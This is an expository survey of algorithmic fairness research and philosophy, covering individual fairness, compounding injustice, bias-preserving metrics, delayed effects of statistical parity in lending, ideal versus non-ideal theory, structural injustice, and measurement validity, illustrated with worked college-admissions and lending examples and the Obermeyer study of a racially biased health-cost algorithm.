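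The "awareness" in the title is awareness of group membership, which the distance d may have to take into account to identify who is similar. Suppose a minority steers its most talented students into engineering and its less talented ones into finance, while the majority does the opposite. An employer who uses finance degrees to find talented people will choose the less talented members of the minority. Statistical parity would not reveal this mistake, because the employer could still be hiring the same share of each group.

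The approach depends on the distance measure, which Dwork and colleagues want to be public and open to revision. They suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organization might propose it. They acknowledge that one of the most challenging parts of their approach is justifying the assumption that such a measure is available.

If two groups differ on average by the chosen measure, an individually fair classifier can accept them at different rates. The largest possible gap is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for its distribution to match the other's. Suppose group B has the same distribution of scores as group A on a 100-point test, but shifted down 10 points, and each point counts as a distance of 0.01. Acceptance rates can then differ by up to 10 percentage points.

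According to Dwork and colleagues, an institution that also wants equal rates has two options. It can require similar treatment only within each group, or it can change the distance so that the strongest members of B count as similar to the strongest members of A. The argument for changing the distance would be that the scores miss potential that people lacked the resources to develop. The mathematics works equally well with either distance, so the choice between them needs some other justification.

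### True qualities and observed features

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, explain why people disagree about the distance. They divide a decision into three spaces. The construct space contains the qualities an institution would like to base its decision on, such as an applicant's perseverance. The observed space contains what it can measure, such as answers to a survey about perseverance. The decision space contains the results, such as admission or rejection. Fairness requires similar decisions for people with similar true qualities, but a model has only the observed features, so anyone who calls its decisions fair must assume something about how those features relate to the qualities.

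Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions:

- "What you see is what you get": differences between people's observed features closely match the differences between their true qualities.
- "We're all equal": the true qualities have nearly the same distribution in every group, so a large gap between groups in the data must come from the way someone observed them.

Treating people with similar recorded features similarly is fair if those features can be trusted. If the groups are equal in the traits the features are meant to measure, statistical parity prevents what Friedler and colleagues call discrimination, which is distorting differences between groups more than differences within them. Each policy can go wrong if its assumption is false.

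Both assumptions can be false at once. Suppose members of B are really 4 points behind on the quality a college cares about, and the test widens the gap by another 6. A member of B who scores 64 is then equal to a member of A who scores 70. A common cutoff of 70 is too strict for B, and lowering B's cutoff to 60 to equalize admissions is too lenient.

Friedler and colleagues also allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups do differ but an institution should treat them as if they didn't, because the difference comes from things outside people's control. They use one axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same. But adopting the axiom means making a factual claim under the first reading and a moral decision under the second.

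### One cutoff, two reasons

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply to a college that admits everyone who scores at least 70 on a test. In group A, 20 people score 50, 20 score 60, 20 score 70, 20 score 80, and 20 score 90. Members of group B attended worse schools, and their scores are each 10 points lower, ranging from 40 to 80. The college admits 60 people from A and 40 from B. If it lowered the cutoff for B to 60, it would admit 60 from each.

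Suppose also that a student's percentage chance of graduating equals their present ability, and that the test measures group A correctly. Group B's scores have two possible explanations.

| | The test understates B's ability by 10 points | Worse schools lowered B's ability by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Present ability of B applicants who score 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Expected graduates among those 20 people | 14 | 12 |
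| Expected graduates among the 20 A applicants who score 60 | 12 | 12 |
| Expected graduates among the 20 A applicants who score 70 | 14 | 14 |

If the test understates the ability of people from B, the lower cutoff corrects that error. It admits people from B who are as able as the people from A who score 70, so a college that cared only about graduation would adopt it.

If worse schools lowered ability, the 20 extra people from B are as able as 20 people from A whom the college still rejects. Using the same lower cutoff for B is now a moral choice about who bears the burden of the bad schools. A common cutoff leaves that burden on the applicants from B. If the college lowers the cutoff for them, it may have to pay for tutoring and can expect eight of the 20 new students to leave without a degree. If places are limited, some applicants from A will also lose theirs.

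The college can find out which explanation is right by admitting some people from B who score 60. If they graduate as often as people from A who score 70, the test understated their ability (assuming graduation is a fair measure). A model trained on these results, with group membership among its inputs, would correct for this because doing so improves accuracy. If instead the schools lowered their ability, the most accurate model gives everyone who scores 60 the same 60 percent chance, and more data won't change that.

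Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, mark this difference by adding a fourth space, which contains people's potential at birth. They call whatever turns equal potential into unequal ability "life's bias". They borrow an example from Reuben Binns, in which lenders' records show that women repay less often than men. Lenders may have given men more time to pay, which would make women look like worse borrowers than they are. Or women may more often be single parents and have more trouble repaying, in which case the records are right and life's bias explains the gap.

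Life's bias need not be unjust. Parents who read bedtime stories may raise their children's test scores, and some philosophers think the resulting advantage is never unjust, even if bedtime reading is more common in some cultures than in others. To decide whether B's lower scores need a remedy, the college has to explain how they arose and judge which inequalities are unjust.

### Compounding an injustice

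Hellman (2020) gives a reason to act on such a view in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, whose central claim is that people have a moral reason not to compound an earlier injustice. Someone compounds an injustice if they take it, or its immediate effects, as a reason for acting and thereby make the harm worse. Hellman expects errors to become rarer as data collection improves, and accurately recorded injustices to become more important as a result.

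In one of Hellman's cases, Amy is a victim of domestic abuse, which makes her more likely to die in the coming year. A life insurer that charges her more because of this adds a financial harm to the physical and emotional ones. In another case, Aliyah went to an underfunded school and lacks the skills that employers want. An employer that rejects her isn't responsible for the school, but it chose its hiring criteria knowing that such schools exist.

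Finding different predictors may not help. Suppose Darnell earns little because employers have discriminated against him. To avoid penalizing him for that, a lender stops using income and trains a model to predict repayment from credit history, health and marital status instead. But low pay can damage a person's credit and make marriage less likely, and the stress of discrimination can damage health, so the lender may still be acting on the effects of the same injustice.

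Other reasons can outweigh the duty, but Hellman thinks it is strong enough to require the insurer to charge Amy average rates, even though its other customers would pay slightly more. An insurer that did this alone could lose those customers to competitors, so a law may be necessary. Many American states have one. In hiring and lending, the duty might help only applicants who fall just short of the usual standard.

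The duty gives the college a reason to admit people from B whose schools were unjustly bad. But a lower cutoff for everyone in B wouldn't help exactly the people the duty covers, because an applicant from A who went to an equally bad school has the same claim, and an applicant from B who went to an excellent one may have none. Hellman would let institutions act on the best evidence they have about who suffered an injustice, and would give the reason less weight when that evidence is weak.

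### Inequality that follows group lines

In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) focuses on the future instead, arguing that inequality does more damage when it follows lines such as race or gender than when the same amount is spread without a pattern.

Stereotypes are one mechanism. If employers notice that race correlates with skills, they may use race as a shortcut for judging applicants. People who expect to be rejected then have less reason to acquire skills, which strengthens the correlation. Segregation adds to the problem because people whose friends and neighbors are also poor have fewer contacts who can help them find work. Stigma can also make the public less sympathetic. Eidelson's example is American society's different responses to crack addiction among black people and opioid addiction among white people.

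Accurate selection sustains the pattern. Even if the college knew exactly who would do best, people from B would be underrepresented because of their schools. Real predictions make this worse, because disadvantaged people who would excel tend to have less in common with other top performers. An institution that picks the applicants it is most sure of will often miss them.

Eidelson's reason to admit more people from B covers applicants whom Hellman's duty leaves out, such as the one from an excellent school, since admitting that person also weakens the pattern. It would still apply if the pattern had come about innocently. But it doesn't imply that the college wrongs the people it rejects. They would benefit from a change of policy because their success would help solve a wider social problem.

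Eidelson also doubts that compounding an injustice is a distinct wrong. Charging Amy more seems wrong partly because she is already badly off through no fault of her own, but that would be equally true of someone with an unlucky illness. It also seems wrong because the insurer appears to accept domestic abuse by treating it as one more actuarial variable. Beyond these concerns, Eidelson sees no wrong in using an injustice as a reason. *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* raises a related doubt, tracing some of the appeal of the duty not to compound injustice to a different duty of proportionality. It adds that decisions made with algorithms rarely violate some versions of the first duty.

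The objection is stronger for the college than for the insurer. The college would reject anyone with an ability of 60, whatever the cause, and may know nothing about an applicant's school. The insurer bases Amy's rate on the abuse itself, so it is harder to say that her complaint is only about being badly off.

### Metrics that preserve bias

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell apply a similar concern to fairness metrics in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021). They call a metric "bias preserving" if a model that reproduced the recorded outcomes perfectly would always satisfy it. Equalized odds is an example, because such a model makes no errors in any group. In the case where worse schools lowered B's ability, 70 people from A and 60 from B would graduate if admitted. A model that selected exactly those people would satisfy equalized odds and reproduce the whole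 gap in admissions.

The problem is worse when the recorded outcomes are biased decisions. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of a model trained on a bank's past loan approvals. Making the same number of errors in each group shows only that the model is no more biased than the bank was.

A model that reproduces the records perfectly can still fail a "bias transforming" metric, such as statistical parity. An institution that uses such a metric has to decide which existing differences it will accept. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that EU non-discrimination law aims to change society as well as to prevent new discrimination. They therefore recommend bias transforming metrics, and say that institutions may have to justify using bias preserving ones to make decisions about people.

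The labels describe how a metric treats the records and don't predict how using it will affect society. If the college used its model to decide who gets free tutoring, a bias preserving metric would allow it to give more tutoring to B, which could narrow the gap. Statistical parity would require it to tutor equal shares of both groups, even though more people in B need it.

### Do unjust causes always call for parity?

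Hertweck and colleagues offer a counterexample to each half of a rule that many people find natural. Leaving measurement errors aside, the rule is that an institution should enforce statistical parity if, and only if, the groups have equal potential at birth and injustice has since made them unequal.

Suppose every pregnancy starts with the same risk of a painful disorder that greatly shortens the child's life. Discrimination has forced more mothers from a "green" group than from an "orange" group to live near chemical factories, where pollution raises the risk. An expensive treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but causes migraines about once a month. A perfectly accurate test shows which fetuses will develop the disorder, so doctors treat more patients from the green group.

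The unequal treatment rates violate statistical parity, and their cause is unjust. But equalizing them would mean withholding treatment from someone who needs it or giving it to someone who doesn't. Every individual is better off with the accurate result, so nobody has a complaint against it. The people near the factories still have a complaint about the pollution, but unequal treatment rates are the right response to it.

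The example refutes the claim that unjust causes always call for parity. But it differs from most disputes about admissions or loans, because nobody wants a treatment they don't need. A rejected applicant may still want the college place, even if the prediction is accurate. Hertweck and colleagues reply that a degree can also do harm if it is too demanding for the student, as can parole if the prisoner reoffends. Some applicants would be harmed in this way, but 12 of the 20 people from B who score 60 would graduate.

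In the other counterexample, an agency sends drones to rescue people from a flood. It can save the most lives by sending them to a crowded city where most residents are orange. Most green people live in the suburbs, and their chance of rescue might be a tenth as high. The groups live apart only because people mildly prefer neighbors of their own color, so no injustice caused the difference. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness still favors parity, because everyone equally needs saving and nobody deserves a lower chance for living in a suburb. They would weigh parity against the number of lives saved, and don't insist on achieving it fully.

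They concede that this case is less robust. Another problem is that the agency could move closer to parity by favoring the few green people who live in the city, which would do nothing for the suburbs. The complaint seems to be about where people live, and comparing the groups captures it only because they happen to live mostly in different places.

### The case for an accurate prediction

A distorted prediction can harm the people it is meant to help. Eidelson describes a bank whose strict criteria exclude most black applicants for mortgages. If the bank relaxes them, many of the new borrowers may default and face foreclosure or bankruptcy, which would leave them worse off than if they had never borrowed and could strengthen the pattern of racial inequality. Eidelson's own argument would then favor the stricter criteria, even though they widen the racial gap in approvals.

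A lender may also deny that it owes a remedy, since it didn't run the schools or underpay anyone, and a more generous policy may burden customers or rejected applicants who are equally innocent. Hellman agrees that the state is more responsible for Aliyah's lack of skills than the employer is. Special treatment for applicants near the cutoff is also a poor way to help the worst off, who rarely come close to qualifying. Eidelson notes that an employer might help them more by hiring as efficiently as possible and giving them the money it saves.

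That is a good argument against relying on employers alone, but few employers would give the savings away. Even if the state should pay for the remedy, someone has to decide what happens to Aliyah until it does. Hellman argues that an employer is involved in the outcome because it chooses the hiring criteria. This doesn't show how much the employer should sacrifice, which Hellman says depends on the job and the likely effects of hiring someone less qualified.

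The most general argument for accuracy is that institutions should keep facts apart from policy. Jon Kleinberg and co-authors argued in a 2018 paper, which Eidelson quotes, that decision-makers who care about the mix of people selected should keep the most accurate estimate and change how they use it, for example by setting different thresholds. If the college knows that people from B who score 60 have a 60 percent chance of graduating, it can admit them anyway and offer them tutoring. If someone had altered the model to report 70 percent, the same people would get in, but the college wouldn't know they needed more help.

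Mayson (2018), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, makes a similar case about criminal justice. If courts can assess risk reliably, they should respond with support instead of restraint whenever possible, and a risk tool could help them find the people who need support. Less accurate estimates would make those people harder to find.

But keeping facts and policy separate works only if somebody corrects the policy. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* relies on a "(hopefully) benevolent decision-maker" to do so. If a bank applies a fixed threshold to an accurate score without correcting the policy, its applicants bear the full effects of the injustice. The law also limits what the bank can do. Hellman notes that discrimination law forbids classifying people by race or sex in most cases, so the bank usually can't set separate thresholds for black and white applicants.

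### Choosing what to predict

An institution can also change the target variable without falsifying anything. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a model usually predicts what will happen under one particular decision. A bank predicts whether someone will repay its standard loan, but it could also predict whether they would repay a longer loan at a lower interest rate. A court predicts whether a defendant will miss a hearing, but it might be able to prevent the absence with text reminders, transport or childcare.

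The college could choose among three targets:

- who will graduate with the support it offers now;
- who would graduate with a year of tutoring;
- who would have graduated if everyone had gone to equally good schools.

The first two are questions about the actual world. The college can check its answers by admitting students and, for the second, by tutoring some of them. If tutoring helps people from bad schools most, a model trained on the second target will give high scores to more people from B and still be accurate.

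The third target describes a world that never existed, so no student's record can confirm the estimate, which depends on assumptions about how the bad schools affected students. The college may still think this target is the right basis for awarding places, but it can't present the score as a forecast of who will graduate. Even the second target can mislead if the college uses it to admit people and then doesn't pay for the tutors.

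## What should be done when the surrounding institutions are unjust?

In a just society the college would not face this choice, because no applicant would have gone to an unjustly bad school. Philosophers disagree about how much a description of such a society helps people who don't live in one.

### Ideal and non-ideal theory

John Rawls divided the theory of justice into two parts. Ideal theory concerns what a just society would be like if circumstances were favorable and people complied with its principles. Non-ideal theory concerns what to do when they don't, including punishment, just wars and other responses to injustice. Rawls thought ideal theory should come first, because without it reformers would have neither a goal nor a standard for judging how unjust their society is.

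Charles Mills objected that ideal theorists neglect the facts that matter most, including "actual historic oppression and its legacy in the present" (quoted in Sahlgren, *When the Ideal Does Not Compute*). A philosopher who starts by imagining a society without racism may never explain how racism works.

Amartya Sen argued that people don't need a picture of perfect justice to choose between policies, because they can often tell which of two options is more just without knowing what the best possible option would be. He also argued that such a picture isn't enough to make the choice, since two policies can fall short of perfection in different respects.

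Elizabeth Anderson uses affirmative action as an example. Even if colleges in a just society would ignore race, ignoring it now does nothing for students who got a worse education because of their race. Anderson would start from people's complaints, find out what causes the problem, and then decide who should fix it. Ideals are still useful as hypotheses about what would solve the problem, and people should revise them if acting on them doesn't help.

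### Parity as a small-scale ideal

In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) argue that most research on fair machine learning repeats the mistakes of ideal theory on a smaller scale. Their argument has four steps.

1. Researchers describe how decisions would look in a fair world. For example, group membership would make no difference to who gets a loan.
2. They turn the description into a metric, usually a difference between groups, and treat the size of the difference as the distance from the fair world.
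3. They adjust the data, the training or the thresholds to shrink that difference, while keeping the model as accurate or profitable as they can.
4. This procedure requires them to look only at the model and its data. They can complete it without finding out how the difference arose, who is responsible for it or what their adjustment will do to people.

The cause of a gap matters because most metrics are symmetric, meaning that a gap counts the same under them whichever group it favors. At American universities, Asian students are overrepresented relative to white students, and white students relative to black students. Both gaps violate statistical parity, and the metric alone gives no reason to treat them differently. But Asian students are overrepresented despite a history of discrimination against them, while discrimination helped to produce the gap between white and black students.

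It is also hard to tell from a metric who is responsible for remedying a disparity. If race affects people's schooling and their schooling affects whether they get hired, a gap in hiring rates doesn't show how much of the remedy the employer is responsible for.

Fazelpour and Lipton cite a 2018 study by Lipton and others to show how an adjustment can go wrong. The study used real admissions data from a graduate program in computer science to test methods that aim for equal admission rates for men and women without using gender as an input to the model. A model trained this way relied on stand-ins for gender, such as an applicant's subfield. It favored applicants in subfields that women had often chosen, like human-computer interaction, and penalized those in male-dominated ones, like machine learning.

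Suppose a program receives applications from 60 women and 40 men in human-computer interaction, and from 20 women and 80 men in machine learning. It admits 30 percent of applicants in human-computer interaction and 50 percent in machine learning, whatever their gender. Overall, it admits 35 percent of the women and 43 percent of the men. The program can equalize these rates without considering gender by admitting 40 percent of applicants in each field. It then admits six more women in human-computer interaction but two fewer in machine learning, where women were already scarce. The lower admission rate in machine learning also gives future female applicants a new reason to avoid the field.

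This case counts more against combining parity with blindness to gender than against parity itself. If the program could consider gender, it could admit more women in both fields, although the law might forbid that. Even so, the equal rates don't show that women in machine learning have lost places, and a company can still advertise such a result. Fazelpour and Lipton cite the hiring platform Pymetrics, which relied on statistical parity alone to call its system "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias".

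Fazelpour and Lipton also interpret the impossibility theorems as showing the limits of what a single decision-maker can fix. A bank controls its own decisions, but not the many earlier decisions that left its applicants with unequal finances, so it can't remove every disparity by changing its decisions alone. If closing one gap widens another, the bank needs a reason to prioritize one of them, and a description of a world without gaps doesn't provide that reason. Fazelpour and Lipton still regard many metrics as useful diagnostics that can prompt an investigation.

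### When parity lowers credit scores

An institution that closes a gap without considering what happens next can harm the people it means to help. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, demonstrated this with a simple model of lending. In their simulations, borrowers who repay gain 75 points on their credit score and borrowers who default lose 150. A refusal changes nothing. If ρ is a borrower's chance of repaying, the expected change in their score is

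75ρ − 150(1 − ρ)

A loan raises a borrower's score on average when ρ, the probability of repayment, is above two thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns on a repaid loan, the bank breaks even when ρ is 80 percent. A bank that cares only about profit will therefore turn away people with a 70 percent chance of repaying, even though a loan would raise their scores on average. But it won't make loans that it expects to lower anyone's score.

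Now suppose the bank maximizes its profit but must satisfy statistical parity. It has 1,000 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. In group A, 800 people have a 90 percent chance of repaying and 200 have a 40 percent chance. In group B, 20 people have a 90 percent chance, 30 have a 75 percent chance and 50 have a 40 percent chance. The bank earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $400 on each default.

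Without a fairness constraint, the lender would make 800 loans in group A and 20 in group B. Because A is much larger, the most profitable way to equalize the rates is to keep the 800 loans in A and make 80 in B.

| Who gets a loan in group B | Loans | Bank's expected profit on B | Expected change in B's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a 90% chance of repaying | 20 | $1,000 | +10.5 |
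| Also those with a 75% chance | 50 | $250 | +16.1 |
| Also 30 of those with a 40% chance (statistical parity) | 80 | −$5,750 | −1.9 |

The loans to people with a 75 percent chance of repaying raise the group's average score, but the losses from loans to people with a 40 percent chance are larger than everyone's gains.

Liu and colleagues prove that statistical parity will do this kind of harm if the disadvantaged group is a small enough share of the applicants and lending to that group at the rate the bank would choose for the other group would lower its average score. They also ran simulations based on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Parity lowered the average score of black borrowers when a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan. It didn't when a default cost ten times that profit, which makes a bank more cautious with everybody.

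They also considered a rule that the bank must lend to the same share of each group's future repayers, which is one of the two conditions of equalized odds. It did not lower black borrowers' average score in either simulation, though in theory it can, and it can even make a bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would if it were only maximizing profit. Liu and colleagues conclude that neither rule is better in every setting. Both look better if the bank has been underestimating the group, because the extra loans then go to people who are more likely to repay than the bank thinks.

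Their alternative is to choose the threshold that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most, within a limit on how much profit the bank gives up. In the table, this means making 50 loans, which costs the bank $750. This approach requires a good estimate of how a loan affects people, and it treats the credit score as a measure of how well they are doing.

### What later work on feedback found

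Other researchers have since followed such effects over many rounds of decisions and found that satisfying a metric in each round may not produce fairness over the whole period. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) report a more encouraging result in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*. They adapted the same lending model to examine when a bank that gives more weight to fairness has both lower losses and fairer decisions once its applicants return for another loan.

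Their main result concerns a bank that tries to lower the refusal rate of the worse-off group without refusing more people in the other group. Accepting an applicant just below its break-even point costs the bank almost nothing. If they repay and their score rises, they are a more profitable customer next time. A bank that gives fairness little or no weight misses this gain.

In a simulation with the American credit data, the most profitable threshold for black applicants was at first a score of about 655. When repaying a loan added 75 points to a borrower's score, the bank could replace any threshold from about 655 down to about 580 with a lower one that was better for the bank or the applicants and worse for neither. When repaying added 150 points, the same was true down to about 550. The threshold for white applicants did not have to change.

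The gain disappeared when the bank pursued equal refusal rates for their own sake, which led it to refuse more white applicants (a form of levelling down). White people made up 88 percent of the data, so the losses on them outweighed the gains on black applicants.

Valdrighi and colleagues count refusals as a harm to applicants but not falling credit scores, so a policy can do well on their measure and still leave some borrowers worse off. They also warn about banks that judge themselves by accuracy. If repaying never raises a score and defaulting lowers it by 150 points, lending to more black applicants who will probably default improves the bank's accuracy later, because the bank can then correctly refuse the people it has harmed.

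### Changing more than the decision

All these policies leave the bank choosing between a loan and a refusal. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, objects to "formal algorithmic fairness", which evaluates fairness only at the moment of decision. Green argues that past and present discrimination has created conditions that put black people at higher risk of committing crimes. A court using even a perfect risk tool, which would satisfy both calibration and equalized odds, would therefore detain a larger share of black defendants and in effect punish them for conditions that society imposed.

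Green proposes "substantive algorithmic fairness" instead, which involves two kinds of reform. The relational response reduces the inequalities people bring to a decision, and the structural response reduces how much depends on the decision. In college admissions, the relational response would be to give black and white children equally good schooling, and the structural response would be to create more ways to live well without a degree. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) models the structural response by changing how strongly a decision affects people's later lives.

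Green describes these reforms as an escape from the impossibility theorems. The relational response is literally an escape, since the theorems don't apply when groups have equal base rates. The structural response doesn't change the mathematics but makes the conflict between fairness criteria less harmful. If a high risk score led to a text reminder instead of jail, it would matter less which group got more false positives.

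Neither response gives a judge a way to decide what to do with the defendants in court that day. Green's argument is better suited to legislators and to people deciding whether a court should have a risk tool at all. Green worries that adopting such a tool makes detention look like the proper response to risk and so hinders alternatives. This is a claim about politics that may be true in some places and not in others.

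Kasirzadeh (2022) draws on Iris Marion Young's work to reach a similar conclusion in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*. For Young, structural injustice exists when social processes threaten large groups with domination or deprivation while giving others wide opportunities. It can arise even when most people act "within the limits of accepted rules and norms".

Kasirzadeh's example is Mandy, a low-paid single mother of two. A technology company has expanded in her city, and its well-paid employees have driven up the price of housing. Her landlord evicts her to renovate and raise the rent, and she can't afford to rent anywhere else. She applies for a bank loan, which the same company's algorithm now allocates. Under public pressure, the company has made the algorithm satisfy an equal opportunity metric. Mandy gets the largest loan available, and the company announces that it has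 put social justice into practice. But she still can't afford the rent, and she will probably fall into debt.

The loan doesn't address the cause of Mandy's problem, and a fairness metric that covers only loans can't reveal this. The metric still has value, because if the bank had turned Mandy down for being a woman, she would have had a further complaint that fixing the housing market wouldn't have resolved. Kasirzadeh accepts this and treats distributive and structural justice as complements.

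### Who is responsible for repair?

It is hard to say whom Mandy should blame. Her landlord charged what other landlords charge, and the company's employees only bought houses. Young argues that responsibility for structural injustice is forward-looking. In her view, everyone who takes part in the processes that produce it shares a responsibility to help change them, whether or not they did anything wrong.

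How much each person should do depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to act with others. In Mandy's city, the company has the most power, and its employees are privileged enough to spare some time and money. Tenants have the strongest interest in change, and unions or churches may already be able to organize people. Even Mandy has some responsibility for the system that has made her homeless. That may seem harsh, but Young says that for people in weak positions, this responsibility often amounts to criticizing the powerful and organizing to put pressure on them.

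A single company did so much of the damage here that sharing out responsibility may understate its part. The philosopher Maeve McKeown's refinement of Young's account helps with this problem. As *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) explains, McKeown calls a structural injustice avoidable if powerful agents could change it but fail to, and deliberate if they keep it going for their own gain. In both cases, those agents have a moral responsibility to change it. So if the company could build housing or support limits on rent, it owes Mandy more than a fairer algorithm.

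Non-ideal theorists also have to decide what people owe when others don't do their share. Suppose five banks each ought to make ten loans to people whom discrimination has made poor, and four of them refuse. Sahlgren reports three views of such cases that the political theorist Richard North has distinguished. The fifth bank might still owe ten loans, or all 50, or none because the others have broken the arrangement. Owing all 50 could ruin the bank, and owing none lets it use other banks' misconduct as an excuse, so ten seems the most reasonable answer. But then 40 people go without loans, and the bank can't help them by improving its own model, though a regulator could help them by making all five banks comply.

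### Can one make progress without a goal?

Fazelpour and Lipton call for a non-ideal approach but leave open what it would look like in practice. Sahlgren finds six candidates in the literature. Some researchers would give up defining fairness and look for the causes of particular kinds of unfairness. Others follow Sen and rank the available models. A third group keeps a metric as a long-term target and plans steps toward it. The other three approaches consider facts that standard methods leave out: the past injustice behind the data, what people do with a model's predictions, and the failure of other institutions to do their part.

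According to Sahlgren, these approaches are compatible with one another and with the standard one. A theory can be more ideal in one respect and less in another, and simplification can be useful, as when physicists imagine a frictionless surface. Sahlgren also distinguishes working out what fairness is from bringing it about. Most objections to ideal theory concern the second task. The first is still necessary, because "no approach can operate without some theory of ideals".

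Some defenders of Rawls make the stronger claim that reformers need to know their final goal, because a change that improves things now can make that goal harder to reach. Sahlgren cites A. John Simmons, who defends Rawls's view that ideal theory comes first.

Suppose a bank can either quickly bring credit to a poor black neighborhood by opening a separate branch there with its own loans, or spend years making its ordinary loans accessible to everyone. If the goal is only that people can borrow, the separate branch is clear progress. But it might entrench racial division, which matters if the goal is a society that isn't divided by race.

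This is a good reply to anyone who thinks reformers can do without ideals, but Sen doesn't need to think that. Someone comparing the bank's two plans has to know that segregation is bad, but they don't need a complete account of a perfectly just society, let alone its approval rates.

Sahlgren also points out that some faults of fairness metrics have little to do with ideal theory. It is often unclear what a metric stands for, or the metric leaves out important kinds of injustice. A non-ideal theory can have the same faults.

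### Two theorists and one lender

Suppose the 100 applicants from group B have worse finances than group A's because employers have long underpaid them. In a just society, 80 percent of them would have a 90 percent chance of repaying, as in group A, and the bank would lend to 80 percent of each group. Someone who applied ideal theory directly might tell the bank to lend at that rate now. Doing so would lose the bank money on group B and lower the group's average credit score.

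A more careful ideal theorist would keep equal lending as the long-term goal and tell the bank to make 50 loans. Making 50 loans raises the group's scores the most, so more of its members should qualify next time.

A non-ideal theorist could recommend the same 50 loans, but would first ask why people default. If those with a 75 percent chance of repaying miss payments because their wages arrive irregularly, the bank can change the due dates. Another debt probably won't help the people with a 40 percent chance. They need better wages, or the money their employers should have paid them. The bank doesn't owe them that money, but it may have some power over their employers if it lends to those employers too.

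The two theorists would still disagree about the 50 people the bank turns away. The ideal theorist sees the difference between lending to 80 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B as a sign of how much injustice remains, even if nobody at the bank could do better. The non-ideal theorist cares about that difference only because it may help identify complaints that somebody can act on, and would give up equal lending as a goal if it turned out not to help people in group B.

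## Can fairness be measured when merit, need and group membership are not directly observed?

The lender in the last example knew each applicant's group and chance of repaying. Real institutions have to infer both from records, and so does anyone who checks whether their decisions are fair.

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) borrow from the social sciences a way of testing such inferences. They use the word "construct" for a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a patient's need for care. Researchers who use income to measure economic position, for example, would count an artist with large savings and low earnings as badly off.

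Researchers also have to make assumptions about measurement errors. On dating websites, men exaggerate their height more often than women do, and by more. A researcher who ignored this would overestimate the average height difference between men and women, and collecting more profiles wouldn't correct the error.

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives about the same answer when the construct hasn't changed. A model that rated teachers by their students' test results gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years of experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Construct validity is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects.

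| Aspect of validity | Question | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Clifford's scores of 6 and 96 |
| Content | Does the measurement cover what is relevant, and only that? | Income leaves out wealth and education |
| Convergent | Does it agree with trusted measurements of the same thing? | Another teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and students' parents |
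| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else by mistake? | Medical costs also reflect access to care |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that nobody used to build it? | Patients with equal predicted costs are not equally ill |
| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded claims about the construct? | Wealthy students have low incomes but good health |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Teachers "teach to the test" |

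### Predicting costs instead of need

American health systems use risk scores to pick patients with complex illnesses for programs that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used tool, using its inputs, its scores and the later medical records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The tool did not use race. It predicted each patient's total medical costs in the coming year, as a stand-in for need. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their scores were above the 97th percentile.

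| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average costs at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average costs in the top 5 percent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The scores were well calibrated for costs, because black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. But at the same score, black patients were considerably sicker. This is possible because black patients cost $1,801 less a year, on average, than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors could reduce the care that black patients receive. Even a model that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how sick black patients are.

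To see how much the gap mattered, they simulated a world without it. They replaced white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The black share of selected patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A real algorithm probably wouldn't reach that figure, because the simulation used illnesses recorded in the same year the scores were meant to predict and never brought in a sick white patient from below the threshold.

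A more realistic test was to train new models that differed only in their target variable. The table describes the patients each model placed above the 97th percentile.

| Target variable | Share who are black | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
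| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target variable nearly doubled the share of black patients, although every model predicted all three outcomes reasonably well. Doctors who saw the original tool's scores corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2 percent were black; the share would have been 18.3 percent if enrollment had depended on the score alone.

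The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and costs, and this version reduced the excess by 84 percent.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for need. Patients have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, and the black patients made fewer outpatient visits, so the count may understate their illness too. But at the same score, black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function. These measurements have different sources of error, so an error in one of them is unlikely to explain the finding.

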